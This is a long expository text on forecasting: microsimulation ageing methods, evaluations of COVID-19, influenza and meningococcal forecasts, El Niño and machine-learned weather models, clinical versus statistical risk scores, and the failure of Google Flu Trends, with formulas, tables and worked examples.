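A projection by age and sex gives a pension minister the number of people over 65 in 2046, but not their careers, savings or health. Forecasters add these with microsimulation, a calculation on a sample of individual people. *The simulation properties of microsimulation models with static and dynamic ageing* (Dekkers, 2015) compares its two main forms.

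Static ageing keeps the same people in the sample but changes how much each one counts. If a survey of 1,000 people includes 200 over 65, and the population projection puts their share at 30%, the forecaster gives each older person a weight of 1.5 and each younger person a weight of 0.875, so the weighted sample has 300 older and 700 younger people. The forecaster also scales incomes and benefits in line with expected growth, which modellers call uprating.

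Dynamic ageing moves each person forward one year at a time. For each year, the model uses probabilities to determine whether the person marries, has a child, loses a job, falls ill or dies, and adds the year's earnings to their record.

Dekkers argues that static ageing and dynamic models can give identical results under ideal conditions. Any future population that a dynamic model produces is some mix of types of people. If the sample contains all those types, static ageing can reproduce the mix by reweighting the sample. He therefore recommends static ageing, which is much cheaper, as long as the future resembles the present closely enough.

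The weights are hard to find because the forecaster usually has only separate totals, for example that 30% of people will be over 65 and 40% will have a low income. Those totals are consistent with any share of people who are both, from 0 to 30%. Reweighting methods choose the answer closest to today's pattern, so the forecaster assumes that today's link between age and income will last.

This matters for pensions, for example. Suppose women who are now 70 worked for 25 years on average, while women who are now 50 will have worked for 37 years by the time they retire. In a forecast for 20 years ahead, static ageing fills the 70-year-old group with copies of today's 70-year-olds. If pensions are proportional to years of work, the forecast for this group is about a third too low. A dynamic model tracks each woman's career, so it forecasts the 37 years if its employment probabilities are right.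 A recession that put one generation out of work for several years causes a similar error, because static ageing gives every later generation the same gap.

Some apparent weaknesses of static ageing can be fixed. To model a rise in the retirement age from 65 to 67, the forecaster sets the weight of retired 65-year-olds to zero and increases the weight of those who work. If the sample contains no working 65-year-olds, the forecaster can add invented ones with a weight of zero today. If the survey records past earnings, the forecaster can also recalculate each pension under new rules before reweighting. No fix gives a person's lifetime income, because a 50-year-old in the sample represents different people in 2026 and 2046.

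For health needs, reweighting by age and sex holds today's rates constant within each group, an assumption that overstated dementia in the United Kingdom in 2011 by about a third. Adding education or smoking to the weights helps only if the forecaster knows how these traits will change together. Dynamic models can instead track them for each simulated person, as the Austrian care forecast does with education. Zabawa and Mielczarek cite a simulation by Kingston and colleagues that predicts the younger old will need less help in the coming decades. Such a model requires probabilities of falling ill and recovering for every type of person, and estimating them usually requires a survey that follows the same people for years. Dekkers warns that building the model also takes several years.

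## Live forecasts of epidemics and weather

Many epidemic and weather forecasters publish their forecasts before the outcome is known. They find out how good a forecast was within days or weeks, while demographers wait decades to learn this about their projections.

A live forecast is a stricter test than a hindcast, which is a forecast made after the fact. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) argue that hindcasts often look too good. A live forecaster works to a deadline, with late and noisy data and incomplete knowledge of testing and restrictions. Researchers can imitate those conditions later, but they still choose their model knowing roughly what happened.

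Scores from live forecasts are hard to interpret. Teams revise their models as they go, so one score may cover several models under the same name. Teams also join and leave at different times and forecast different places, some harder to forecast than others, and health offices correct their figures for months afterwards. An alarming forecast may also turn out wrong because people react to it by staying at home. Lucas described a similar problem in economic policy, where people's behaviour depends on what they expect.

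### The compartment model

The standard mechanistic model of an epidemic divides a population into three groups: susceptible people, who can catch the disease; infected people, who can pass it on; and recovered people, who are immune. Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues (2024), in *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, give it as a set of differential equations. In daily steps, with S, I and R as shares of the population, it becomes

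S(t+1) = S(t) − βI(t)S(t)

I(t+1) = I(t) + βI(t)S(t) − γI(t)

R(t+1) = R(t) + γI(t)

β is the transmission rate, and γ is the share of infected people who recover each day. The state consists of the three shares, and each step moves people between the groups.

Suppose 1,000 people in a city of a million are infected, β is 0.3 and γ is 0.1. On the first day about 300 people catch the disease and 100 recover, which leaves 1,200 infected. The next day there are 1,440. The number infected grows by a fifth a day until immunity slows the growth. It starts to fall when only a third of the city is still susceptible, because new infections no longer outnumber recoveries. By the end about 95% of the city has had the disease. If 1% of infected people died, a country the size of the United States would lose about three million people.

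Early COVID-19 models of this type predicted millions of deaths if people kept meeting one another as before. Most modellers used the SEIR version, which adds a fourth group (E) for people who are exposed but not yet infectious.

### IHME's fixed curve

IHME, the Seattle centre whose population forecast competes with the UN's, took a different approach in March 2020. Its researchers distrusted the assumption of unchanged behaviour. In Wuhan, the only city where a wave had run its course, deaths had risen and fallen in a roughly symmetric bell shape after the authorities imposed restrictions. So they fitted that shape to deaths elsewhere. According to Findl and Suárez (2021), in *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, the formula for total deaths up to day t was

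D(t) = (p/2) × (1 + erf(a(t − m)))

where p is the final number of deaths, m is the date of the peak, a sets how fast deaths rise, and erf is a standard S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Data on social distancing helped to set the date of the peak. The model was a trend line, with no count of who was infected or still susceptible.

A symmetric curve puts half of all deaths before the peak, so if 10,000 people have died by then, it forecasts a total of 20,000. If deaths then fall half as fast as they rose, another 20,000 people die after the peak, and the true total is 30,000.

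In many places, deaths fell more slowly than they had risen. On 27 March, the model's central forecast for New York was 10,243 deaths, with an upper limit of 26,444. By 22 June, 31,125 people had died there. The model's ranges were also far too narrow. The next outcome should have fallen outside them about 5% of the time, but *Learning as We Go* (2020) found that actual daily deaths did so in 51% to 76% of states. Reporting delays explain part of this because they cause jumps in daily counts that are unrelated to the epidemic.

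*A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) compared four early models, including IHME's, on daily deaths in New York State up to early June. Only 10.2% of the predictions came within 10% of the true number, and no model stood out from the rest. IHME's forecasts of intensive-care beds matched the data only from early May, when the wave was already receding.

On 17 April, before replacing its curve model, IHME modified it to fit a weighted sum of 13 bell curves with peaks two days apart, which allowed a flat top and a slow decline. This raised the forecasts and brought them closer to the data. But a sum of neighbouring bell curves still falls to zero however people behave, and by early May, 31 states were about to relax their restrictions.

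On 4 May, IHME (2020) projected nearly 135,000 American deaths by early August, citing rising mobility and the easing of restrictions. KFF, a health policy organisation, reported that this was almost double IHME's mid-April figure and gave the range as 95,092 to 242,890. The new model was a hybrid that fitted a curve to deaths and then fitted an SEIR model, which IHME said allowed it to predict a resurgence. The count in early August was nearly 160,000, well above the central figure but inside the range.

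Within months, IHME had moved from a curve that assumed one city's response to a model in which the government response depended on the state of the epidemic. In the reference scenario of *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States*, states keep easing restrictions until daily deaths reach 8 per million people, then reimpose them for six weeks.

### The American forecast hub

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public archive of forecasts that teams submitted every week, opened in April 2020. A university laboratory in Massachusetts set it up with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

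Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 of the models on weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. Their baseline forecast repeated the most recent week's death count, with a range around it.

They used the weighted interval score, which rewards narrow ranges that contain the outcome. For a 95% range, the score is the width of the range plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome misses it, and lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 95% range of 100 to 200 deaths and another gives 50 to 300. If 150 people die, the first scores 100 and the second 250. If 210 people die, the first scores 100 + 40 × 10 = 500 and the second still scores 250. The full score is a weighted average over many ranges and the central forecast.

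The table's first two columns compare each model's error with the baseline's, adjusted for how hard its forecasts were. The last column gives the share of outcomes inside the 95% range.

| Model | Interval score (baseline = 1) | Error of central forecast (baseline = 1) | Outcomes in 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 0.66 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 0.67 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 0.70 | 86% |
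| IHME-SEIR | 0.79 | 0.82 | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 1.21 | 31% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 2.74 | 87% |

The hub's ensemble combined all eligible forecasts each week. The ensemble and 17 of the 26 other models beat the baseline, which repeated the previous week's number. About a third of the teams did no better than it.

The best models included some that simulated infection and some that mostly extrapolated. Extra data on mobility or demography didn't guarantee accuracy, and three of the seven best individual models used only counts of cases, hospital patients and deaths. *A Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Epidemiological Models* (Yogurtcu, Rodriguez Messan and colleagues, 2021) scored the hub's forecasts by another method and also found that no type of model dominated.

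On average, the ensemble did only very slightly better than the best single model. But a health department could have chosen the ensemble in advance, whereas nobody knew in April 2020 which team's model would be the best. The ensemble was also the only model to beat the baseline in every location. It rarely made the best individual forecast, but it ranked in the better half more than 75% of the time.

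Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. The baseline, which repeats the last number, lost accuracy even faster because it ignores trends. At one week, 11 models had a better average score than the baseline, and at four weeks 19 did. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for all states, and their error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times their error at one week. Most of the increase came from the forecasts' failure to allow for a new rise in deaths.

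All the forecasters had trouble with turning points. The models generally forecast too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling, as models do when they adjust late. Yogurtcu and colleagues found the same problem in case forecasts, which missed the sudden changes of July and November 2020.

Sudhakar and colleagues found a different bias in the University of Texas model, a compartment model that influenced restrictions in the Austin area. Over 246 forecast dates from August 2020 to April 2022, it tended to forecast too many hospital and intensive-care patients, especially during surges. One plausible reason is that a simulated epidemic with a high transmission rate keeps growing until immunity slows it, while real people become careful much sooner. The study covered only one model in one metropolitan area, so it is weak evidence about compartment models in general.

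### Ten weeks in Germany and Poland

Bracher and colleagues registered their rules for scoring on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts came in, so they could not later choose a measure that suited some models. Thirteen teams then forecast weekly cases and deaths in the two countries until 19 December, as the second wave arrived and governments tightened restrictions.

The table compares the average error of the median of the teams' forecasts with that of the baseline, which again repeated the last week's number.

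| Forecast | Baseline, 1 week | Median, 1 week | Baseline, 2 weeks | Median, 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, Germany | 18,475 | 11,534 | 32,690 | 37,620 |
| Cases, Poland | 28,164 | 14,196 | 52,890 | 39,829 |
| Deaths, Germany | 479 | 200 | 835 | 334 |
| Deaths, Poland | 437 | 215 | 834 | 471 |

Several models and the combined forecasts beat the baseline for deaths three or even four weeks ahead, but almost no forecast beat it by much for cases beyond one or two weeks. Deaths are easier to forecast because they follow infections by weeks, so most of the people who will die in the next fortnight have already caught the disease. A forecast of cases depends on infections that haven't happened yet, and new restrictions can prevent them.

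German cases stopped growing in early November, soon after a partial lockdown and a change in testing rules, and many models overshot. The baseline always predicts a plateau, so it did well for about half the period. The change in testing also made forecasting harder because it altered what counted as a reported case. Similar instability in the data undermined Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from web searches. In Poland, the authorities added 22,000 old cases to the record on a single day in November, and only two teams, both Polish, accounted for it.

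German deaths then rose faster than most models forecast. Total cases were flat until early December, but cases among the oldest people were still climbing, and most models had no age groups. The planner in the town of young and old people made the same mistake by applying one average rate to a changing mix of ages.

Bracher and colleagues found no type of model that did better than the others. Growth-rate models tended to overshoot when trends changed. One of the more successful forecasts was the average of guesses that experts and amateurs entered in a web application. People can adjust their forecasts as soon as a lockdown is announced, whereas a fitted model adjusts only after the lockdown shows in the data.

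The combined forecasts were good but not clearly better than the best single models, unlike in the United States. Giving more weight to models with good recent scores didn't help, possibly because teams kept revising their models. The test was short, covering ten weeks of one wave before vaccines and new variants.

### Forecasts months ahead

About half of the models at the American hub forecast no more than four weeks ahead, but some went much further. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, used the hub's forecasts to study which model features help at long range. They collected 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths from 61 models, made between April 2020 and March 2021 for up to 20 weeks ahead, and classified the models by type. On average, accuracy fell by 8% for each extra week.

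Models that did not specify causes beat ordinary compartment models at short range, but ordinary compartment models did better beyond four to five weeks. Compartment models that reset their state before forecasting did best on average at both ranges.

Resetting means replacing the model's own estimate of the present with one that fits the latest data. Suppose a compartment model has run since March and calculates that 15,000 people in a state are infected in October, while recent deaths imply 10,000. Without a reset, its forecast starts 50% too high, even if its transmission rate is right. With a reset, the model starts from recent data, as an autoregressive model does, and then calculates how the epidemic will change from the causes of that change.

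These comparisons show which features were associated with accuracy, but teams that reset their state may also have been more skilled in other ways. Rahmandad and colleagues also had to classify each team by its most recent method, so they counted IHME's model as mechanistic throughout, although it had begun as a fitted curve and was still called "IHME-CurveFit" at the hub.

They therefore built a deliberately simple SEIR model and removed one feature at a time. Its main addition was a transmission rate that falls when people notice deaths:

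β = β₀ × w / (1 + a × f)^k

Here β₀ is the rate without precautions, w is an effect of the weather, f is the recent death rate as people perceive it, and a and k measure how strongly they respond. Suppose each infected person would infect three others without precautions, a is 0.5 and k is 1. When people perceive 4 deaths per million a day, transmission falls to a third and each infected person infects just one other. The epidemic shrinks when f is above that level and grows when it is below. Since f lags behind actual deaths, people take precautions late and drop them late, so the epidemic comes in waves.

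Rahmandad and colleagues ran the model from 46 dates for 53 states and territories, using only the deaths and cases known at the time. It had smaller errors than the median of the hub's models. The features mattered at different ranges:

- Without the response to deaths, the model did much worse than the median forecast and worse than most individual models.
- Resetting the state helped noticeably up to about eight weeks ahead, but not beyond.
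- The effect of the weather added most at long range.

Beyond five weeks, only IHME's model and another mechanistic model that also reset its state forecast better than the simple model. IHME's earlier curve had failed in New York, but the team had since changed its model.

People's response to deaths also explains why a forecast that repeats the last number is hard to beat. If precautions keep pushing the number of people each patient infects back toward one, deaths tend to stay near their current level. The best models beat this forecast at every horizon, but their lead stopped growing after about 12 weeks.

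The simple model is a hindcast, and Rahmandad and colleagues concede that they designed it knowing how the pandemic had gone. It also fits only one year, before vaccines and the Delta variant changed the course of deaths. The model assumes that people respond to deaths in a fixed way, which could stop being true once they tire of precautions or feel safe after vaccination.

A live test in France gave weaker results in the same direction. In *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19-related hospital strain in France*, Massey, Boennec and colleagues (2024) checked the forecasts of intensive-care occupancy that they had published in 2021, using a compartment model, for France and its regions. Two weeks ahead, the compartment model beat a forecast of no change in only 4 of 14 areas, and a combination of two statistical methods beat the compartment model in 5. Four weeks ahead, no statistical method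 did significantly better than the compartment model in any area, and the compartment model did significantly better than at least one of them in 7. The mechanistic models tested by Béchade and colleagues also did relatively better at the longer horizon on simulated epidemics, but most of that gain disappeared on real data.

Error measures can make long-range forecasts seem better than they are. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared seven global models. For forecasts released in October 2020, the median error in total deaths since the pandemic began rose from 1.0% at one week to 26.9% at 12 weeks. If 200,000 people have died and 5,000 more die next week, a forecast of 7,000 for the week is 40% too high, but the forecast total is only 1% too high. Forecasts of when deaths would peak were off by 8 days one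 week before the peak and by 29 days eight weeks before. Most of the researchers worked at IHME, and IHME's model was among the most accurate.

### A vaccine in the middle of the record

Most COVID-19 evaluations end before vaccines were introduced or cover only the first months of their use. Vaccination against meningococcal disease, a rare and dangerous bacterial infection, has a longer record. American teenagers have had a routine vaccine since 2005, and health authorities added a booster at 16 in 2011.

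Cascante-Vega, Galanti and colleagues forecast monthly American cases of invasive meningococcal disease one to six months ahead for 2006 to 2020 (*Inference of transmission dynamics and retrospective forecast of invasive meningococcal disease*, 2023). They compared seasonal and non-seasonal ARIMA models with three mechanistic models, which divide people into susceptible people, healthy carriers of the bacterium and patients. The first keeps all rates constant, the second lets contact between people vary with the season, and the third lets a carrier's chance of falling ill vary with the season.

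The mechanistic models had smaller errors than ARIMA at every horizon, both before and after 2011. ARIMA also gave very wide forecast ranges. The constant model did best before 2011, and the model with a seasonal risk of illness did best over the whole period.

None of the mechanistic models included the vaccine. Their forecasts still worked because a statistical filter adjusted the models' states and rates every month to fit the latest cases. The estimated share of carriers fell from 6.0% before 2011 to 1.6% afterwards, and the forecasts started from the lower level. Starting from the right state was enough to forecast up to six months ahead, but a forecast made in 2010 for 2015 would have needed a model that included the vaccine.

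These were hindcasts, and two of the models included a seasonal cycle length that Cascante-Vega and colleagues estimated from the whole record, including data from after each forecast date. The constant model didn't use that estimate and still beat ARIMA.

### Influenza seasons

The CDC also runs a live flu challenge, FluSight, in which teams forecast hospital admissions every week of the season. Flu returns every year, so forecasters can learn from past seasons, which they couldn't do for COVID-19 in 2020.

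The best models still change from year to year. According to *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations*, only three models ranked in the top five in both 2022–23 and 2023–24. Two were ensembles, and the third, MOBS Gleam, simulates how people spread the disease as they travel. The others in the top five were a mix of statistical, mechanistic and machine-learning models.

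Lemaitre and Lessler (2026), in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, describe a case where one team's rank rose almost from bottom to top. Their program, Influpaint, treats a flu season as a picture in which each pixel shows the number of cases in one place and week. It learns what such pictures look like from real and simulated seasons, then completes a new season's picture from its first weeks, without stepping forward from week to week.

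In 2023–24, Influpaint ranked 24th of 27 models by absolute error and did worse than the baseline on a relative score. In 2024–25, after changes to the program and its training data, it ranked first of 36 by absolute error. Both the model and the season had changed, so these results are not a record of one method over two years. Influpaint ranked only 11th on the relative score in 2024–25, probably because absolute errors depend mostly on large states and peak weeks, while a relative score gives more weight to other states and weeks.

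The 2024–25 season also differed from the two before it. Admissions peaked in February instead of December, at more than 50,000 a week, compared with fewer than 30,000 in either earlier season, and there were two peaks. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* reports that a model that fits its step to recent data alone beat both the baseline and one of the best established models in the first five weeks. Such a model relies little on past seasons, so a late start is less likely to throw off its forecasts, though five weeks are a small sample.

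A forecaster's score depends on the season as well as the model. *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, a 2026 study, finds that Californian flu seasons with more hospital admissions were more predictable.

### El Niño

Bracher and colleagues point out that epidemic forecasters face difficulties that weather forecasters do not, chiefly the social and political reactions that shape an epidemic. Publishing a storm's forecast doesn't change its path. Weather services also update their models' state several times a day by combining the latest forecast with new measurements from satellites, balloons and ground stations. They understand the physics of how weather changes from one state to the next far better than anyone knows how people will behave.

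Physical models still don't always forecast better than statistical ones. El Niño, a warming of the eastern and central tropical Pacific, returns every few years and affects rainfall in much of the world. Forecasters predict it months ahead with two kinds of model. Statistical models relate recent sea temperatures and winds to the sea temperature some months later, while dynamical models calculate the movements of ocean and air step by step.

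In 2012 the climate scientist Anthony Barnston and colleagues compared live forecasts from 12 dynamical and 8 statistical models between 2002 and 2011. The dynamical models were slightly but significantly more accurate on average for forecasts that started around the middle of the year, when prediction is hardest. Most of this advantage came from the most advanced dynamical models. Earlier comparisons had found no such advantage.

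The live forecasts were somewhat less accurate than those from the simpler models of the 1980s and 1990s. To find out why, Barnston and colleagues ran hindcasts for 1981 to 2011 and found that El Niño had been harder to predict after 2002. Once they adjusted for this, the newer forecasts were slightly better. As with flu, when models are compared across different years, one can look better because its years were easier to predict.

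Seven years later, Yoo-Geun Ham and colleagues trained a neural network to predict El Niño from maps of ocean temperature. In hindcasts, its forecasts were useful up to 17 months ahead, longer than those of the leading dynamical models. The observational record contains too few El Niños to train such a network, so they trained this statistical model first on the output of dynamical climate models and then on observations.

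### Weather models that learn their step

Since about 2022, researchers have built global weather models whose time step is learned from data instead of derived from physical equations. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023), a typical example, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours from now. Repeating this step 40 times gives a ten-day forecast. DeepMind trained GraphCast on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. In tests on later years, it was more accurate than the European weather centre's leading physical model on 90% of 1,380 measures.

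GraphCast is an autoregressive model with a very large state, but it still depends on physics. Both the reconstructed weather it learned from and the starting state of each forecast come from a physical model corrected by observations.

A learned step might fail when the weather leaves the range of the training data. Thomas Rackow and colleagues tested this in 2024 by starting three such models from simulated weather in a pre-industrial climate, in today's climate and in one 2.9 °C warmer. The models made skilful forecasts in all three climates, probably because the physical laws that govern how air moves over a few days are the same in each. But two of the three models drifted colder in the warmer climate, and two drifted warmer in the pre-industrial climate. They were returning toward the average climate of their training data, as an autoregressive model does after a location shift.

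Extreme events are a harder test. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues retrained a learned weather model after removing all tropical cyclones of category 3 and above from its training data. The retrained model could not forecast the strongest storms and predicted weaker ones instead. When they removed these cyclones from the data for only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there to some extent, because its training data included similar storms elsewhere.

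## Risk scores and regressions in everyday use

Courts and hospitals mostly forecast with static regressions. Weather services correct the state of their models several times a day, but these regressions have no state to correct, and some keep the same coefficients for more than a decade. Their risk scores often predict better than the experts who use them, as long as the underlying rates have not changed.

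### Why a score usually beats an expert

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared the predictions of trained professionals with those of fixed rules when both had the same information about a person and a short list of possible outcomes. The earliest study he found was Burgess's work on Illinois parolees. Burgess also asked two prison psychiatrists for their predictions. The table gives the share of predictions that came true, as reported by Recht.

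| Forecaster | Predicted to keep parole | Predicted to violate parole |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist A | 85% | 30% |
| Psychiatrist B | 80% | 51% |
| Points score, cut-off at ten | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also call a man uncertain, while the score gave a prediction for everyone.

Later reviews had similar results. In 2000, Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 comparisons and found that mechanical rules did clearly better than clinicians in 46% of them, about equally well in 48%, and clearly worse in under 6%. A 2006 review of 48 comparisons favoured the statistical method in 52% and the clinician in 10%. An experiment by Dressel and Farid had suggested that laypeople could match an algorithm at predicting reoffending. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated it in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result, but the algorithms beat people on three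 other datasets. The gap was especially wide when participants weren't told straight away whether each answer was right, and judges rarely find this out quickly, if at all.

Recht's explanation is short enough to write out. Take all the people who look identical in the data, and suppose a share q of them reoffend. The forecaster gives each the same probability p and pays the squared error, which averages

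q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

If a forecaster assigns probability p to each member of a group whose actual rate is q, the expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). No forecaster can reduce the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. If q is 30%, predicting 30% gives an error of 0.21 and predicting 50% gives 0.25. A table of past rates is the obvious estimate of q, so an expert with the same data can beat it only by estimating the group's future rate more accurately.

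The argument is narrower than its conclusion might suggest. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions and for turning what they see in a patient into data. His example of what a table misses is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. An observer who knows about the leg has information that the table lacks. Meehl thought someone should still count how often such judgments turn out right.

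For the table to beat an expert, average error also has to be what matters, and the future has to resemble the past. Suppose the rate q falls from 30% to 15% and the table still gives 30%. Its mean squared error is then 0.15, compared with 0.1275 for a forecaster who knew the new rate. If the new cases are completely unlike the old ones, Recht notes, the expert can't predict them well either. But an expert who has noticed a partial change could beat the table, unless its owner updates it too.

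### Wrong rates and wrong order

A score can lose calibration or ranking accuracy. It loses calibration when its probabilities no longer match the actual rates, for example when 15 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 30% reoffend. It loses ranking accuracy when people with high scores are no longer more likely to reoffend than people with low scores. If every person's risk halves, the ranking is as accurate as before, but all the probabilities are wrong. The AUC, which ecologists used to compare species distribution models, depends only on the ranking.

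How much each failure matters depends on the decision. A charity with 100 places for the families at greatest risk needs only a correct ranking of families. A judge who detains everyone above a 10% risk of violence needs accurate probabilities, and so does a doctor deciding whether to withdraw life support.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of poor calibration and poor ranking in tools already in use. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Some places that use it have a rate of violent reoffending less than a tenth of the rate in those cases, so its thresholds lead judges to detain too many people even if it ranks defendants correctly. Epic, an American health software company, sold a sepsis warning tool to hundreds of hospitals. Epic put the tool's AUC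 between 0.76 and 0.83, but an outside study in 2021 measured 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. Adjusting the tool's probabilities would not have improved how it ranked patients.

### Chicago children born a decade apart

Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, tested whether a score fitted to one generation works for the next. They used a study that began in the mid-1990s with a representative sample of Chicago children, and linked 1,057 of them to Illinois arrest records up to 2020. When the study began, the older cohort, born between 1979 and 1988, were 9, 12 or 15, and the younger cohort were newborns.

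The researchers fitted models to the older cohort to predict whether a person would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied them to the younger cohort. The short list of predictors had six items: sex, race or ethnicity, self-control in adolescence, family poverty, and the caregiver's marital status and immigrant generation. The long list had 35, including psychological, family and neighbourhood measures. The table compares a logistic regression on the short list with a lasso on the long list. A logistic regression adds up weighted predictors to get the log-odds of arrest. A lasso is a version that shrinks the weights so that the model fits less noise.

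| | 6 predictors | 35 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, older cohort | 0.726 | 0.730 |
| AUC, younger cohort | 0.669 | 0.712 |
| Calibration slope, older cohort | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Calibration slope, younger cohort | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Overprediction, younger cohort | 89% | 56% |

A calibration slope of 0.53 means that a predicted risk of 40% corresponded to an actual arrest rate of about 21%. The 89% overprediction comes from dividing 1 by 0.53, which gives 1.89. Random forests, which can pick up complicated interactions, overpredicted by a similar amount.

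The longer list of predictors helped but left more than half of the overprediction in place, and some of the gain may come from the lasso rather than the extra data. Adding criminal history, which real risk tools rely on heavily, also helped only partly. Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021), in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, had asked whether it could correct this sort of bias. When Montana and colleagues included arrests at 17 or 18 and predicted arrests from 19 to 24, the slopes for the younger cohort rose only to 0.6 and 0.74, which still means overpredicting by 67% and 35%. Adding neighbourhood poverty and similar census measures at ages 9, 13 and 17 made no difference, and neither did leaving out drug arrests. The models overpredicted within every racial group, among people with very low self-control, and among those in the top quarter of predicted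 risk.

The main reason is that the arrest rate fell. The older children grew up during the violence of the early 1990s, and arrests in Chicago for the major types of offence have since dropped by at least two thirds. In an earlier analysis of the same children, changes in behaviour and changes in policing each explained about half of the gap between cohorts. Robert Sampson, one of the four researchers, reports in his 2026 book *Marked by Time* that at age 20, people from the 1980s cohort with high self-control had the same arrest rate as people from the 1990s cohort with low self-control. Self-control still distinguished people at higher and lower risk of arrest within each cohort about as well as before, so this is the kind of location shift that econometricians blame for most forecast failures.

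Other relations changed between the cohorts. Having a single caregiver raised the risk of arrest much more in the younger cohort than in the older one. Having a first-generation immigrant caregiver was associated with fewer arrests in the older cohort but more in the younger.

Montana and colleagues also report that ranking deteriorated. They ranked the younger cohort with a model fitted to each cohort, and on average only 53% of the top quarter was the same in both rankings, compared with 25% expected by chance. When they compared different types of model fitted to the older cohort, 65% to 98% of the top quarter matched, and they conclude that the difference comes from cohort change. That conclusion seems too strong to me from this comparison alone, because models fitted to the same people share the same sampling noise, and models fitted to two small samples from an unchanging city would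 also have produced somewhat different rankings.

The short list's AUC fell from 0.726 to 0.669, which is cleaner evidence, although overfitting probably inflated the older figure a little.

The study covers the general population of one city rather than defendants, and crime fell unusually steeply. Many of the trends have since levelled off or reversed, so a score fitted to the younger cohort might underpredict risk for the next one.

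Adding predictors to a risk score carries another danger, because an arrest depends on the police as well as on the person. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* is about models that use arrest as a stand-in for crime. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but the police patrol one twice as heavily. Adding the neighbourhood to the model will improve its predictions of arrests but worsen its predictions of crime.

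### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, estimated the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Official figures came out a week or two late, so the aim was to forecast the present. The original model was a static regression with one input:

logit(I) = α × logit(Q) + ε

Here, I is the share of visits, Q is the share of Google searches related to flu in the same week, and logit(p) is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If α = 1 and both shares are small, doubling the share of flu searches doubles the estimate, regardless of why people searched.

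Google's engineers chose the search terms by testing 50 million candidates against 1,152 data points, so some were bound to fit by accident. The engineers removed searches about high school basketball, which has the same season as flu, but the terms they kept still partly tracked winter. The model missed the swine flu of 2009, which spread outside the usual season, and Google revised the model that year.

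Between August 2011 and September 2013 the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in early 2013 they were more than double the official figure. Changes to Google's search engine are a likelier cause than press coverage of a bad flu season. Google began suggesting related searches in 2011 and listing possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever in 2012, and both changes probably raised Q without more people falling ill. Press coverage may also have led healthy people to search for flu, but the errors went on for two years, and earlier flu scares hadn't caused anything like them.

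Flu Trends' errors were easy to correct because one week's error predicted the next week's. In the test period, Flu Trends was off by 0.49 percentage points on average. A model using only the season and official data about two weeks old was off by 0.31, and combining it with Flu Trends reduced the error to 0.23. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, found that repeating the latest official figure gave better forecasts than Flu Trends did.

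These comparisons were somewhat unfair to Google, because the official figure for a week also has errors when first released and is revised as late reports from doctors arrive. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, compared Google's errors with those of the first release. Outside 2012–13, Google's mean squared error was still 2.5 times as large, though its estimate arrived about a week sooner. In 2012–13 it was 33 times as large. They then corrected each Google estimate with a regression on the previous three weeks of Google and official data. This cut the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, and brought it below the error of the first official release. Adding the corrected estimates to an ARIMA model also improved forecasts up to four weeks ahead in nearly every region.

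Google made a similar change itself, but late. The original model used official data only when engineers retrained it, not during the season (Stefansen, 2014, *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*). Google retrained it for 2013–14, and Stefansen judged that its errors had returned to their historic range. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*) were less impressed. For 2014–15 Google introduced a model that took in official data as the season went on. Kandula and Shaman found that this model was not markedly better, because its squared error was still nearly three times that of the first official release.

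In August 2015 Google stopped publishing flu estimates and offered its search data to research groups and the CDC (*The Next Chapter for Flu Trends*, 2015). The company told MobiHealthNews that the decision did not reflect a loss of confidence in the data (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*). Kandula and Shaman suspect that the service's reputation for overestimating contributed to the decision.

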